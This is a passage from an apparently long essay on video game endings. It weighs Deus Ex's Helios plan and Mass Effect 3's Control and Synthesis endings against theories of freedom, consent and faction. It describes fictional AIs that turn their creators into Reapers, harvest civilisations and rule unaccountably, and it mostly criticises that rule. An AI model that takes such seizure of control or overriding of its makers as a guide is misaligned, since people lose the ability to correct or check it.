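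JC could reply that Helios knows how strongly people want things as well as how they rank them. If the 40 people who put the clinic first are desperate for it and everyone else cares only mildly, that looks like a good reason to build it. Arrow's proof doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only rankings. But Helios would then need a way to compare the strength of one person's wish with another's. It would also have to decide whether a few desperate people should outweigh many mildly inconvenienced ones, and whether a fanatic should get his way because he wants it more than anyone else. Reasonable people disagree about these questions, and reading their minds more closely would only show that they disagree.

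Elected governments face the same problem. Cycles seem to be uncommon in large elections, but they are easy to produce when people divide money. If three equal groups share a fixed sum, any two can form a majority and take the third's share, and the losing group can then tempt one of the others with a better offer. When a parliament deals with such a dispute, someone decides the order of the votes, and the losers can see who it was and campaign against her. Under JC's plan, Helios would choose the method, apply it and announce what the people want. It would have a great deal of discretion, and the claim that it was only carrying out their wishes would make that discretion hard to notice.

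### Changing one's mind

Helios would register the opinions people already have, but public debate also changes those opinions. Suppose a town is considering whether to close its main street to cars. The shopkeepers are against it because they need deliveries, and the parents are for it because their children walk to school that way. A poll would find two opposing camps. At a meeting, someone might learn that the deliveries all come before seven in the morning and propose closing the street at eight. Most people would be happy with this, but an earlier poll would not have found it because nobody had thought of it yet.

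Helios might think of a solution, since it knows everyone's timetable, but the townspeople wouldn't learn why their neighbours had objected. People who argue in public also have to offer reasons that others could accept. A shopkeeper who privately wants to ruin a competitor won't say so at a meeting, and may eventually drop the idea because he has no respectable argument for it. If Helios simply adds up wishes, it has to decide whether to count the shopkeeper's.

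In the script, JC describes only exchanges between a person and Helios, and he doesn't say how citizens would persuade one another. His plan doesn't forbid debate, though. People could argue all day and let Helios register their conclusions in the evening, and they might argue better if biomods had made them calmer and better informed.

Another difficulty arises if the same system improves people's minds and then asks for their opinions. ApostleCorp would presumably have to define an emotionally sound mind. Nassif would like to eliminate "manic emotional states", but an official might easily see one in a man who is furious that his street has had no clean water for a month. If biomods calmed him down, Helios would register less anger about the water even though it was no cleaner. Biomods could even eliminate preference cycles by making everyone want the same things, but then consulting people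 would serve little purpose.

### Privacy and refusal

Alex asks JC about someone who doesn't want anyone peeking into his mind. JC replies that Alex will see the arrangement is for the best if he thinks about it. When Alex says that isn't an answer, JC insists it is and returns to Tocqueville's account of an all-knowing mind. JC explains why it would be useful for Helios to know everything, but he doesn't say whether a person could refuse, which is what Alex wanted to know.

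Elections use secret ballots so that nobody can reward or punish people for their votes. Helios would know how everyone felt about its rule, and it would also run the police and the courts. Even if it never punished anyone for an opinion, people would have to take that on trust.

A ballot also lets voters decide which of their wishes to act on. A woman whose brother has been murdered may long for the killer's death but vote against the death penalty because she has thought about it and believes it is wrong. She could enter that decision at a terminal, but a system that read her thoughts directly would find both her longing and her principle and would have to choose between them for her.

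JC says only that people who resist "will recognize true equality". If the nanotechnology reaches everyone, nobody can refuse it, and JC will have altered every human body without asking, as Shepard can do in *Mass Effect 3*. If people can stay out, they will live under laws made from everyone else's wishes. Someone who doesn't vote today is in a similar position, but she can still take the government to court or stand for office next time, whereas under JC's plan the AI that made the law would also hear her case.

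If most people wanted Helios to stop governing, it would have to step down for JC's system to be a democracy. JC never says it would, and Helios would also be the one counting the wishes. In an ordinary election, the parties send observers to watch the count, but nobody outside Helios could follow billions of opinions changing daily.

### Representing people whom nobody answers

JC's strongest argument is the state of the world he wants to replace. In The Cutting Room Floor's script, a woman in a Seattle bar asks Alex to help free her boyfriend, a pilot the WTO has locked up over unpaid fees. Officials don't answer her calls, and she supposes she is "too poor for anybody to care about". An official inside the enclave complains that half the old city is banging on the walls for citizenship. Outside Cairo, toxic debris from old nanotechnology is making villagers ill, and some people claim the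 WTO could clean it up but won't.

Helios would hear all of these people every day, whether or not they had citizenship, free time, good connections or the confidence to speak at a meeting. Real elections also miss people who can't get to a polling station, and politicians have little reason to listen to groups who rarely vote. If JC's system worked as he describes, it would probably give the poor more attention than any government in the game has.

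Like its intelligence in the first game, Helios's ability to read everyone's wishes only shows that it would be worth consulting. Helios could tell an elected council that 300 villagers were ill and publish the figure, and voters could remove the council if it did nothing.

### Whether this is the best ending

In PC Gamer's view, the developers preferred JC's ending. It calls the plan wildly idealistic, but says that it seems to lead to a perfect society, with "a big thumbs up from Ion Storm". Some players also consider it the most hopeful of the four endings. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction is more reserved. It says only that JC envisions a perfect posthuman democracy, and lists this alongside the other factions' aims without ranking them.

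JC's future looks good compared with the alternatives. But an ending can show a contented world without showing how that world would deal with a dissenter or a mistake.

In the early script, Dumier also warns Alex about JC himself, saying that Helios devoured JC long ago and that the hybrid may be following a machine's agenda in disguise. Dumier has good reason to say this, because he wants to keep biomods out of JC's hands. TV Tropes considers him wrong on at least part of it, but points out that a player heading for the Helios ending can't get the dialogue that proves it. *Renegade Ending*, Graves's guide to the path where Alex turns against everyone, explains that if Alex destroys the Helios uplink, JC comes back to life as a mortal human and attacks. Some of the man evidently survived the merger, though players only learn this if they destroy the uplink.

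## Mass Effect 3: the Catalyst's offer and the Control ending

Unlike JC Denton, who hears from three rivals before he decides who should govern, Commander Shepard hears from only one adviser, which commands the enemy. At the end of *Mass Effect 3*, Shepard is on the Citadel, a giant space station, while the allied fleets fight the Reapers outside. The allies have brought a weapon called the Crucible to the station. Its design came from earlier civilisations, and the allies don't fully understand what it does. An AI in the form of a child introduces itself as the Catalyst, says it controls the Reapers, and explains how Shepard could use the weapon.

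### Why the Reapers kill

"The created will always rebel against their creators," the Catalyst says, and it calls the Reapers its solution. How much more it explains depends on what the player asks. Its answers in *Mass Effect 3* add up to this argument:

1. Organic species build synthetics, or thinking machines, to improve their own lives.
2. The improvements reach a limit unless the synthetics can evolve.
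3. Synthetics that evolve will surpass their creators, and conflict always follows.
4. If nobody intervenes, synthetics will eventually destroy all organic life.
5. Harvesting advanced civilisations in time prevents this, because it spares the younger species and preserves the harvested ones in the form of Reapers.

The Catalyst concludes that the harvests protect life. It denies that the Reapers are at war with anyone, and compares them to a fire, which burns by nature. Unlike a fire, the Catalyst has reasons for what it does, and Shepard can question whether they are good.

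The harvest "preserves" people only in a very limited sense, as a museum would preserve a language if it recorded the last speakers and then killed them. Shepard says that people would rather keep their own form, and the Catalyst replies that they can't.

The claim that conflict leads to extermination is also weak. The geth defeated their makers, the quarians, but drove them into exile instead of wiping them out. By the finale, Shepard may have even better evidence against the claim, having persuaded the two sides to stop fighting and join the war against the Reapers. A contributor to TV Tropes argues that every violent AI in the series except the Catalyst turned violent because frightened organics struck first. If so, fear of rebellion causes the rebellions, and the Catalyst's doctrine would make them more likely.

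In *Mass Effect Retrospective 49*, the critic Young adds the case of EDI, an AI that the ruthless organisation Cerberus built with Reaper technology and kept under restraints. Once free of them, she fell in love with the ship's pilot and repeatedly risked her life for her friends. Young points out that the only AIs that seem to threaten organic life are the ones meant to save it from AI.

Shepard cannot tell the Catalyst about the peace between the geth and the quarians. A player who let one side exterminate the other has fewer examples of organics and machines cooperating, but has still worked with EDI, the Normandy's AI.

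The Catalyst could answer that the peace won't last. It says this about the aftermath of Destroy, and it could say the same about a recent ceasefire. Its case would be stronger without the word "always". If the risk of a war that ends all organic life were only 1% in any century, the chance of getting through the 500 centuries between harvests would be 0.99 to the power of 500, which is less than 1%. On those numbers, one friendly geth fleet is very weak evidence that the peace will last.

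But this assumes that the risk never falls, and people would presumably get better at living with thinking machines over a thousand years. The calculation also doesn't justify a harvest, because a fleet that can exterminate every advanced civilisation could instead intervene when two of them go to war.

The Catalyst's evidence is poor as well. *Leviathan*, an add-on from August 2012, reveals that the Catalyst's makers were an ancient species who had watched lesser species build machines that then killed them. The Catalyst tried to keep the peace between organics and synthetics, and failed. Since then it has harvested each advanced civilisation before finding out whether that one would have made peace with its machines, so it cannot know how many would have succeeded.

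The Catalyst is the clearest case in the game of a creation destroying its creators. It turned them into the first Reaper against their will. With the add-on installed, Shepard can confront it about this. It replies that its creators were part of the problem they had asked it to solve, and that it is only "facilitating their request".

### Four options and a score

Shepard's arrival convinces the Catalyst that the harvests will no longer work. The Catalyst can't bring about a new solution on its own, so Shepard has to choose one.

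Destroy would kill EDI and the geth along with the Reapers, and the Catalyst adds that Shepard is partly synthetic too. Shepard dies in both Control and Synthesis, and Synthesis also alters every living thing in the galaxy.

The Refuse ending, added in the Extended Cut, leaves everyone free to fight on, but they lose. The Reapers complete the harvest, killing nearly everyone Shepard set out to save. The only consolation is a record that Liara T'Soni, a scientist in Shepard's crew, has prepared for whoever comes next. In an earlier scene of *Mass Effect 3*, she worries about how easily their knowledge of the Reapers could disappear again. A Siliconera writer counts refusal as a kind of victory because the next cycle's people defeat the Reapers with the record's help.

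Players don't always get the whole menu. The game adds up the troops, ships and other resources that they have gathered and uses the total to decide which options appear and how much damage each does. In the original release and the Extended Cut, it first multiplies this total by a readiness percentage, which players could raise in the multiplayer mode. The Legendary Edition, the 2021 remaster, drops the percentage and uses the total alone. RPG Site's *Mass Effect 3 Endings guide* gives these thresholds:

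| What the player gets | Original release | Extended Cut | Legendary Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A choice between Destroy and Control | Above 1,750 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Little damage from either one | 2,650 | 2,650 | 5,200 |
| Synthesis as a third option | Above 2,800 | 2,800 | 6,200 |
| A chance that Shepard survives Destroy | 4,000 | 3,100 | 7,400 |

The first two columns aren't directly comparable with the third. At 50% readiness, a player needed a total of about 5,600 to see Synthesis in the original game, not far from the 6,200 the remaster requires.

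Some figures differ in other guides. Fextralife puts the first threshold at 1,750, even though its guide covers the Refuse ending, which only the Extended Cut has. GamesRadar's *Mass Effect 3 endings and how to get the best ending* gives 1,750 and 2,800 as totals, but these look like the older, multiplied scores.

Below the first threshold, the player gets a single option, which depends on whether Shepard destroyed or saved an enemy station called the Collector Base at the end of *Mass Effect 2*. Saving it leads to Control, and destroying it leads to Destroy. A badly prepared player can therefore end up with Control without having preferred it to Destroy.

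Low scores also change the consequences of the options. If the Crucible is badly damaged, the Catalyst warns that few organics will survive Destroy, and Fextralife describes the blast as wiping out most human life on Earth. If the Crucible is intact, the Catalyst expects no more losses than the war has already caused. A player who picks Control at a low score may simply be trying to keep people alive.

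The score measures military strength, not Shepard's fitness to rule, so a cruel Shepard with a large fleet gets the same offer as a kind one.

### The new commander

The Catalyst is open about what Shepard would lose by choosing Control, saying, "You will control us, but you will lose everything you have." Shepard's body would dissolve, but the thoughts and memories would continue. The resulting mind would know that humanity exists but lose its connection to it. The Catalyst admits that it doesn't look forward to being replaced, but it would have no choice. Shepard could then direct the Reapers "as you see fit".

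Shepard takes hold of the controls and dies, and the Reapers break off their attack. In the Extended Cut, the Reapers then repair the mass relays, the devices that allow travel between distant stars, and help rebuild. Shepard's voice narrates all this.

The ruler's monologue in the Control ending depends on how the player has behaved. Throughout the trilogy, the game tracks Shepard's conduct, awarding Paragon points for diplomacy and compassion and Renegade points for intimidation and ruthlessness. Both versions of the monologue begin "Eternal. Infinite. Immortal." and in both the ruler promises to watch over Shepard's old friends. The Paragon ruler calls itself a "guardian for the many" and wants everyone to have a voice in their future. The Renegade ruler cares more about strength and believes it is the leader the galaxy needs.

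RPG Site describes the difference in tone between the Paragon and Renegade versions as slight. The two rulers hardly differ politically, because both command the same fleet and neither sets a date for giving it up. Ordinary people would see Reapers repairing relays in either case. They can't see Shepard's moral record, so they might not find out which ruler they had until they did something it disliked.

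It is also unclear whether the ruler is still Shepard. The Siliconera writer notices that the voice seems to treat Shepard's life as separate from its own. If Shepard has died and a new being has inherited her memories, then a player who chose Control out of trust in Shepard has given the fleet to someone else, who presumably resembles her closely at first.

### The Illusive Man tried this already

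Before the Catalyst offers Shepard control of the Reapers, the Illusive Man, who leads Cerberus, spends the whole game trying to get it. He thinks destroying them would waste their power, which he wants for humanity. Shepard opposes him throughout, and the two meet on the Citadel minutes before the Catalyst appears. By then the Reapers have indoctrinated the Illusive Man. Indoctrination gradually turns people into servants of the Reapers while they go on believing that their decisions are their own. Shepard can make him realise what has happened, in which case he shoots himself.

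When the Catalyst describes Control, Shepard says the Illusive Man was right after all. The Catalyst agrees, but says he could never have taken control "because we already controlled him".

The Illusive Man's example should worry Shepard. He felt sure that he was the master, as someone under Reaper influence would, so Shepard's own confidence is no evidence of independence. The only assurance comes from the Catalyst, whose fleet would survive under Control and die under Destroy. Some players even suspect that the whole offer is a deception.

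A defender of Control can reply that the Catalyst has little need to lie. The Reapers are winning, and if Shepard refuses to act, they complete the harvest. The Extended Cut also shows them obeying once Shepard takes control. A player may know this from an earlier playthrough, but Shepard has to decide without knowing it.

Even if Shepard is free of Reaper influence, the Illusive Man is a bad precedent. He too wanted to use the Reaper fleet for good, but his idea of good favoured humans. Nothing in the Catalyst's offer would stop a Shepard with the same prejudice from carrying out the Illusive Man's plan.

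### A kind master

If the offer is honest and Shepard turns out to be kind, whether the people of the galaxy are free depends on what freedom is. Isaiah Berlin understood one kind of freedom as the absence of interference, and he accepted that a liberal-minded despot could allow his subjects a good deal of it. The people of the galaxy would have much of this freedom under a guardian who watches over them and rarely intervenes.

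Philip Pettit, who understands freedom as non-domination, would still call them unfree, because the guardian could interfere whenever it chose. He compares people in this position to a slave with a good-natured master. The slave may go years without an unwelcome order, but he has reason to keep the master happy, and may flatter him or avoid asking for things.

Under Control, a colony that wanted to build warships or a new kind of AI could similarly start by wondering what the Reapers might think. If it dropped the plan, Shepard would have changed the colony's policy without giving an order. The Paragon ruler's wish that everyone should have a voice doesn't help much, because the ruler can change its mind and take that voice away.

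Pettit doesn't object to all interference. In one of his examples, a drinker gives a friend the key to the drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If the friend refuses to hand it over tonight, he interferes with the drinker but doesn't dominate him, because the drinker set the terms and can end the arrangement. A law can work the same way if the people living under it have enough control over the government. Shepard wasn't given control of the Reapers on such terms, and nobody can revoke it.

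Other philosophers think Pettit asks too much. Matthew Kramer imagines a gentle giant, stronger and cleverer than the villagers around him, who could easily become a tyrant but loathes the idea and goes off to live alone. Kramer finds it odd to call the villagers unfree if there is practically no chance that the giant will ever trouble them. For him, freedom depends on how likely interference is, not on whether someone could interfere.

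This objection to Pettit is serious, but it does little to defend Control. Shepard keeps the Reapers in the sky as a guard force rather than withdrawing from society, and intends to use them against anyone who threatens the peace. On Kramer's own view, a great deal depends on how sure people can be that the ruler will stay gentle for as long as it lasts.

### Ten thousand years of Shepard

The Siliconera writer worries that after hundreds or thousands of years, with the war a distant memory, the ruler might lose touch with ordinary people, dislike their choices and start the harvests again. A Renegade seems especially likely to do so.

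Shepard's friends would eventually die, although Liara, whose species lives for many centuries, would outlive most of them. The ruler would have no body and no equals, and it would have taken over from the Catalyst, which says it embodies the collective intelligence of all Reapers. A mind that spent thousands of years like that would probably not keep the same priorities.

Stable values might not be enough either. The Catalyst's makers built it to bring about peace between organics and synthetics, and it insists that it is still doing so. It could have begun the harvests without giving up that goal, because repeated failures had convinced it that nothing else worked. Shepard would have the same fleet and a similar aim, and might one day face a similar run of failures.

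*Transcriptions of in-game Mass Effect Trilogy Conversations* (2020), a fan archive, contrasts EDI, who can rewrite her own core code, with the Catalyst, which the archive's compiler says can't. The game doesn't establish which one the new ruler would resemble. A ruler like the Catalyst might keep Shepard's values for ever, along with any mistakes in them, while one like EDI could correct a mistake but could also remove a scruple that had become inconvenient.

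Nobody else could correct it. The allies built the Crucible because their fleets couldn't defeat the Reapers by ordinary means. A second Crucible is conceivable, since the Catalyst wrongly believed it had eradicated the design. But the builders would have to hide their work from a ruler who remembers what the first one could do.

That leaves Shepard's character as the only safeguard. A Paragon Shepard has a good character, tested over three games. But she passed those tests with a crew who could argue, threaten to leave or point out what she had missed, whereas the Reapers will just obey. Players may trust a Shepard whose decisions they made, but many of the galaxy's inhabitants have never met her.

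### In defence of Control

The best argument for Control is that the other options are terrible. Control ends the war at once, when people are dying every hour. If the player has gathered enough military strength, only Shepard is certain to die. Destroy would kill all the geth, even if the player has spent hours persuading the quarians that the geth are people. Pettit's theory can explain what is wrong with living under a guardian, but the geth can't benefit from freedom if they are dead. Unlike Synthesis, Control also leaves people's bodies unchanged.

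The galaxy wasn't free of domination before the war, either. The krogan, a warlike species, face extinction because the salarians designed a genetic weapon against them and the turians used it. Shepard's fleet could prevent another such attack, and krogan families might reasonably prefer a distant guardian to the neighbours who attacked them. Pettit also wants a power strong enough to protect the weak from the strong, but he adds that the people under it must control it, and the galaxy's people have no control over Shepard.

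Rebuilding is a weaker argument for Control than it looks. In the original release, the relays blew up whichever option the player chose. Windows Central's *Mass Effect 3's ending revisited* points out that, by the game's lore, this would have killed billions. The Extended Cut added the Reapers' repairs, but in that version the survivors also repair the relays if a well-prepared player chooses Destroy. Control may make recovery faster, but the galaxy can recover without it.

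As with Helios, the emergency doesn't justify permanent rule. Shepard could stop the war, finish the repairs and let the Citadel Council, the galaxy's main governing body, veto any further use of the Reapers. Pettit wouldn't count this veto as control over Shepard, because Shepard could ignore it. To free people from this power, Shepard would probably have to fly the Reapers into a star, which would also destroy whatever remains of the civilisations stored inside them.

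## Mass Effect 3: the Synthesis ending

Synthesis leaves the Reapers without a commander, unlike Control, which gives them a new one. Shepard dies, the war stops, and every living thing in the galaxy becomes partly organic and partly synthetic at the same moment. The Catalyst prefers this option, calling it "the ideal solution", and thinks that life would have reached it eventually.

GameRevolution's *Mass Effect 3 Extended Cut Review* mentions the ending's notorious nickname, "the Disney ending". It does look happy, because only Shepard has to die, no species goes extinct and no one becomes ruler of the galaxy. But Synthesis also permanently alters everyone's body, without anyone except Shepard having a say.

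### What Shepard sets off

Shepard jumps into a beam of energy at the center of the Crucible. In *Mass Effect 3*'s Extended Cut, the Catalyst explains that this will break down Shepard's "organic energy" and disperse it. That energy combines with the Crucible's power to start a chain reaction that gives all life "a new framework. A new...DNA." This makes no sense as biology, since the geth are software and have no cells to hold DNA.

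In the Catalyst's view, organics seek perfection through technology and synthetics seek it through understanding. Synthesis therefore builds technology into organic bodies and gives synthetics an understanding of organic life.

Synthesis is an odd remedy for the war between the quarians and the geth. The quarians attacked because they feared their machines, so they needed to understand the other side better. But the Catalyst promises them better bodies and promises understanding to the geth, who had already been willing to make peace.

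Synthesis also affects more life than the harvests did. The Reapers kill advanced civilisations and leave younger species alone, but Synthesis alters "all organic life in the galaxy", including people who have never left their planet, built a machine that could rebel or heard of the Reapers.

### EDI's account

The original release showed very little of what followed Synthesis. A writer for The Escapist chose it to give all life a peaceful future, but felt empty afterwards because the game didn't reveal whether Shepard's friends were alive. The Extended Cut added an epilogue narrated by EDI (Fextralife, *Extended Cut*).

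EDI credits Shepard's sacrifice with permanently changing the relationship between organics and synthetics. She says both now understand each other, which is more than the Catalyst promised. The Reapers voluntarily help to rebuild and share the knowledge of the civilisations they harvested. EDI thinks people might even overcome death and reach a form of existence she can't imagine as the differences between organics and synthetics disappear.

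Part of her speech depends on what happened between the geth and the quarians. If they made peace, she says that organics and synthetics can now live together. She is cheerful even if the conflict ended in genocide. If the geth wiped out the quarians, she says that synthetics are free to choose their own paths, and if the quarians wiped out the geth, she says that organics no longer need to fear what they create.

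The pictures that accompany her speech are more specific. Synthesis cures the krogan of the genophage, the genetic weapon that threatens them with extinction, even if Shepard sabotaged the cure. Quarians, whose weak immune systems normally confine them to sealed suits, appear without the suits, but only if they made peace with the geth. If the geth are dead, the quarians still wear them, so Synthesis evidently doesn't perfect every body on its own.

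The epilogue leaves several important questions open, including whether minds are now linked. The Catalyst says the harvested civilisations "will be connected to all of us", which could mean anything from a shared library to a shared consciousness. Shepard's crew still gather to mourn and comfort one another, so they apparently remain separate people.

It is harder to tell whether people can still disagree after Synthesis. In some playthroughs, the krogan leader is Wreav, who wants revenge on the species that used the genophage against his people. If the player cures the genophage and then picks Destroy or Control, Wreav gathers an army. Under Synthesis, he seems to give up his plans, and the krogan rebuild instead. He may now understand his old enemies well enough to forgive them, or he may have lost the capacity to stay angry, and the epilogue fits both explanations.

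The behavior of the people in London raises a similar doubt. They are rebuilding the city beside the Reapers, who were slaughtering them only a short time before. Real people do reconcile with former enemies, but it usually takes years, and some of the bereaved never do.

The Reapers also keep their weapons. Nobody commands them, and EDI describes nothing that would stop them from changing their minds. Philip Pettit would presumably object to this as much as to Shepard's command of the fleet, since everyone still depends on the goodwill of a force that nobody can check.

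### Peace without politics

Synthesis is a political choice even though it doesn't install a government. Politics is largely about how people who want different things can live under the same rules, and Synthesis tries to solve that problem by changing the people.

In a 1787 essay on factions, James Madison wrote that there were two ways to remove their causes. A state could destroy liberty, which he thought worse than faction itself, or give every citizen the same opinions, passions and interests, which he thought impracticable. He concluded that a government should control the effects of faction instead. The Catalyst believes that the difference between organic and synthetic life causes their conflict, and it has the technology to remove that difference, though it doesn't promise identical opinions.

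The Synthesis ending seems to overrate both the difference between organics and synthetics and the value of understanding. Young points out that the conflict with the geth had mattered less to the galaxy's history than others that involved only organics, such as the krogan rebellions and the genophage. Two brothers who understand each other perfectly may still both want their father's farm. If Synthesis only adds understanding, people will still have disputes and need courts; to end the disputes, it would also have to change what people want.

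The Catalyst's approval of Synthesis isn't much comfort either. An essay on Ruined Chapel compares the Catalyst to a forest ranger, because its job is to prevent chaos and any orderly way of doing so will satisfy it. It would therefore be satisfied whether people were contented or had become unable to object.

The krogan in *Mass Effect* have already been subjected to such a policy. The salarians and turians used the genophage to contain them because they thought the krogan too numerous and aggressive to live with safely. Synthesis cures the genophage but repeats its method, altering people's bodies without their agreement to prevent a war. It is far kinder, since the krogan gain from it rather than losing their children. But a player who condemned the genophage for treating a species as an engineering problem should also be uneasy about Synthesis, which treats every species that way.

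### Someone who would have refused

In Uncanny Magazine's *Trash Fantasias, or Why Mass Effect 3's Ending Was Bad Actually*, the critic Katherine Cross accepts that Synthesis seems like the best ending and says she would find it cool. She objects because every being in the galaxy has to submit to it, and she imagines that billions would have profound personal, moral or spiritual reasons to refuse. Other critics had defended the endings as a rebuke to the usual fantasy of the all-powerful hero. Cross thinks they are "the most toxic power fantasy writ large", because they let one person decide the fate of entire species and ways of life.

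Cross also complains that nothing in the text challenges the decision. That is slightly unfair to the Extended Cut, where Shepard can say, "You're asking me to change everything...everyone. I can't make that decision. I won't." The Catalyst asks why not, points out that synthetics are already part of Shepard, and asks whether Shepard can imagine life without them. This doesn't address Shepard's worry about deciding for everyone else, because it is only about what Shepard is used to. The conversation then moves on, and the player can choose Synthesis anyway.

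Input's *mass effect 3 works better as propaganda than rpg* goes further than Cross. It describes Synthesis as the genetic assimilation of all races into one and calls this morally identical to what the Reapers do. That claim is too strong, because the Reapers kill the people they assimilate, while the krogan and quarians in the epilogue are alive and still recognisably krogan and quarian.

A single unwilling person is enough to raise the consent objection, even without that comparison. Javik, an optional member of Shepard's crew, is the last of the Protheans, whom the Reapers destroyed in the previous cycle. The Reapers turned what was left of his species into the Collectors, genetically altered servants who abduct human colonists in *Mass Effect 2*. Javik distrusts all thinking machines, and he has better reasons than almost anyone alive to refuse to become part machine. He would surely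 have said no if Shepard had asked him.

Suppose Javik still objects after the change. His body now contains what he most hates, and no doctor can take it out. He can't move somewhere Synthesis hasn't reached, and he can't confront the person who did this to him, because Shepard is dead.

If he is delighted instead, he may have discovered that living with machines is better than he feared. But if Synthesis can change how people feel, his delight might be another of its effects, and he has no way to find out. A man under hypnosis may be glad of it, but his gladness doesn't show that the hypnotist was right to hypnotize him. The same doubt applies to EDI's cheerful narration, since Synthesis changed her too.

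The Catalyst seems to recognise that willingness matters. It says it tried "a similar solution" before and failed because organics weren't ready, and that nobody can force Synthesis. Then it tells Shepard, "You are ready. And you may choose it." Shepard may well be ready, but the Catalyst treats her choice as the whole galaxy's, even though Javik, for one, isn't ready.

### Replies to the objection

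Defenders of Synthesis can reply that Shepard has to impose something on everyone. If Shepard refuses to choose, the Reapers kill nearly everybody, and Destroy and Control also reshape the galaxy without a vote. The critic Kenneth Shepard, whom Cross quotes, similarly defends the endings by saying, "There are no perfect outcomes." Lack of consent alone can't rule out Synthesis, because it would rule out the other options too.

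That's true, but some impositions are worse than others. A surgeon who finds an unconscious man bleeding may operate without his consent, because he would otherwise die and would almost certainly have agreed. She may not also straighten his nose, even if he'd look better. Stopping the Reapers is like stopping the bleeding, but rebuilding every body in the galaxy goes well beyond that. The Catalyst deserves some of the blame for offering such poor options, which makes Shepard easier to forgive but doesn't give Javik a reason to accept what happened to him.

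The case for Synthesis is much stronger against Destroy, which kills EDI and any surviving geth, who never agreed to die. Under Synthesis, Javik loses control over one very important matter but keeps his life, whereas under Destroy the geth would lose everything. Anyone who takes consent seriously has to count the consent of EDI and the geth too. If Shepard had to choose between the two, altering everyone would be easier to justify than killing a whole people, provided that it left their minds their own.

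But Control also spares the geth, and it leaves people's bodies alone. A player who prefers Synthesis to Control needs a different reason, most likely that Control sets up a permanent ruler. This is a fair objection, although a ruler might one day step down, and people could hardly get their old bodies back.

A more philosophical defence is that nobody consents to the condition they are born into. For people born after Synthesis, a hybrid body will be ordinary, and they would have little ground for complaint if it is a good one. The defence therefore works for future generations, but it doesn't justify changing Javik's body, because he already had one and a settled view about what should go into it. If it did, it would permit anyone to do anything to another person's body, on the ground that that person hadn't chosen the old one either.

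The Catalyst also suggests that Synthesis is inevitable now that it is possible, in which case Shepard would only be deciding when it happens. But people who might accept Synthesis one day haven't agreed to it now. If they would come to want it, that is a reason to let them choose it in their own time, and only the Reapers' attack prevents this.

### Saren and the husks

Saren, the main enemy in the first game, also champions the union of organics and machines. He is an agent of the Citadel Council who has come to serve a Reaper called Sovereign and carries its implants in his body. In their last confrontation, he tells Shepard that he combines the strengths of organics and machines with the weaknesses of neither, and calls himself the next step in the evolution of organic life. The Catalyst's description of Synthesis as "the final evolution of all life" sounds uncomfortably similar. *Transcriptions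 of in-game Mass Effect Trilogy Conversations* lists Saren's conversations as crucial for understanding both indoctrination and Synthesis.

Saren's union with machines goes badly. Like the Illusive Man, he believes he is acting freely. Shepard can convince him that he isn't, in which case he shoots himself. Sovereign then uses the implants to make his corpse keep fighting.

Saren hadn't always been an enthusiast. According to the Mass Effect Wiki, when he was young, a monolith was transforming members of his species and threatened to spread its effect to their home planet. Saren destroyed the temple that housed it, with his brother inside. His later conversion is a good reason to be careful about Javik's hypothetical one, because someone with strong, well-founded objections to a transformation can end up praising it for reasons unrelated to its merits.

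The Reapers' other fusions are no more attractive. The Reapers fill human corpses with machinery to make husks, which they use as infantry, and their own bodies combine machinery with material from the species they harvest.

A defender of Synthesis can answer that the harm in all these cases came from outside control, not from combining people with machines. Sovereign controlled Saren, and the Reapers control the husks, but the epilogue doesn't show anyone controlling people after Synthesis. Shepard also has synthetic implants, which the organisation Cerberus used to bring her back from the dead, and she still makes her own decisions. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that joining flesh and machine is wrong in itself. It is less reassuring about the decision to choose Synthesis, because Shepard has to take the Catalyst's word that nobody will control the people it changes.

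### Better bodies

Academic critics have discussed the series' cyborgs as examples of the posthuman, a term for beings, or ways of thinking about beings, that go beyond the traditional idea of the human. Julia Spahn's *Posthuman = Postgender?* (2014) finds two versions of it in *Mass Effect*. In the popular culture version, the mind is separate from the body, and technology will overcome physical weakness and perfect the body. Theoretical posthumanism rejects that picture and treats "the human" as an unstable idea.

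Synthesis falls on both sides of this distinction. It breaks down the boundary between people and machines, which a theoretical posthumanist might welcome. But the Catalyst talks repeatedly about perfection, as popular culture does, and expects evolution to end there. If what it means to be human keeps changing, it can't have a final version, and it would be strange to let a single decision fix one for everybody.

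The talk of perfection also implies that the old bodies were defective. In *Sick, Slow, Cyborg*, Adan Jerreat-Poole uses disability studies to look for moments of discomfort that disrupt the trilogy's story of hyper-able bodies performing extraordinary feats. Synthesis would remove such moments entirely. Many people would be grateful, as a quarian who can finally take off her suit presumably is, but others might not want the improvement. Some Deaf people, for example, decline cochlear implants because they regard deafness as part of belonging to a community with its own language. Synthesis could end such a community without physically harming any of its members.

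The most persuasive form of the charge that Synthesis erases difference is that people's different views about which differences are worth keeping no longer count. The species themselves survive, contrary to Input's description.

Jordan Youngblood suggests that players might not notice because almost everything they do in these games feeds into larger calculations, including which communities are worth the effort of keeping alive. Youngblood argues that a successful player learns "in essence, biopolitics", the management of populations as living resources. The finale fits this argument well, since a player who has gathered enough ships and troops unlocks the option to redesign the populations that supplied them.

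### An earlier version of the offer

BioWare's developers have said more about how the ending was made than about what they wanted Synthesis to mean. In PC Gamer's *One early idea for Mass Effect 3's ending involved a reaper god*, former members of the team recall that the final version came together very late. Animation director Dave Wilkinson worked on an earlier version from notes by project lead Casey Hudson. In that draft, Shepard plugs into the Citadel and meets a queen of the Reapers instead of the Catalyst.

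The queen's servants have locked her away because she argued that they couldn't keep destroying civilisations for ever. She thinks the Reapers need to evolve but can't do so alone because their AI is limited. Her solution is Synthesis, which in Wilkinson's retelling means sending "the best parts of you and the best parts of me" out to the universe.

The queen's offer would have been easier to trust than the Catalyst's, since she had opposed the harvests and suffered for it. Unlike the Catalyst, she wanted to help her own kind develop, and didn't claim that organics and synthetics were bound to destroy each other. But she and Shepard would still have decided between them which of their parts were best, and everyone else would have had to live with their choice.

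Synthesis was also "the ending everybody could get" in this draft, while the others apparently depended on how the player had behaved. In the finished game it is the hardest option to unlock, which PC Gamer's writer takes as a sign that it is the best. If so, the developers changed their minds about how special it should be.

BioWare didn't change the ending again when players protested. Its press release, which a forum user reposted as *BioWare Announces Mass Effect 3*, promised more clarity and deeper insight into how each player's journey concluded. *In Transmedia Res* (Blomquist, 2023) quotes Hudson's reason for keeping the endings: "that's not our story, we wouldn't know how to write that story". The Extended Cut therefore let Shepard protest that nobody should make this decision for everyone, but still left the decision to Shepard.

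## Other games that offer a machine ruler

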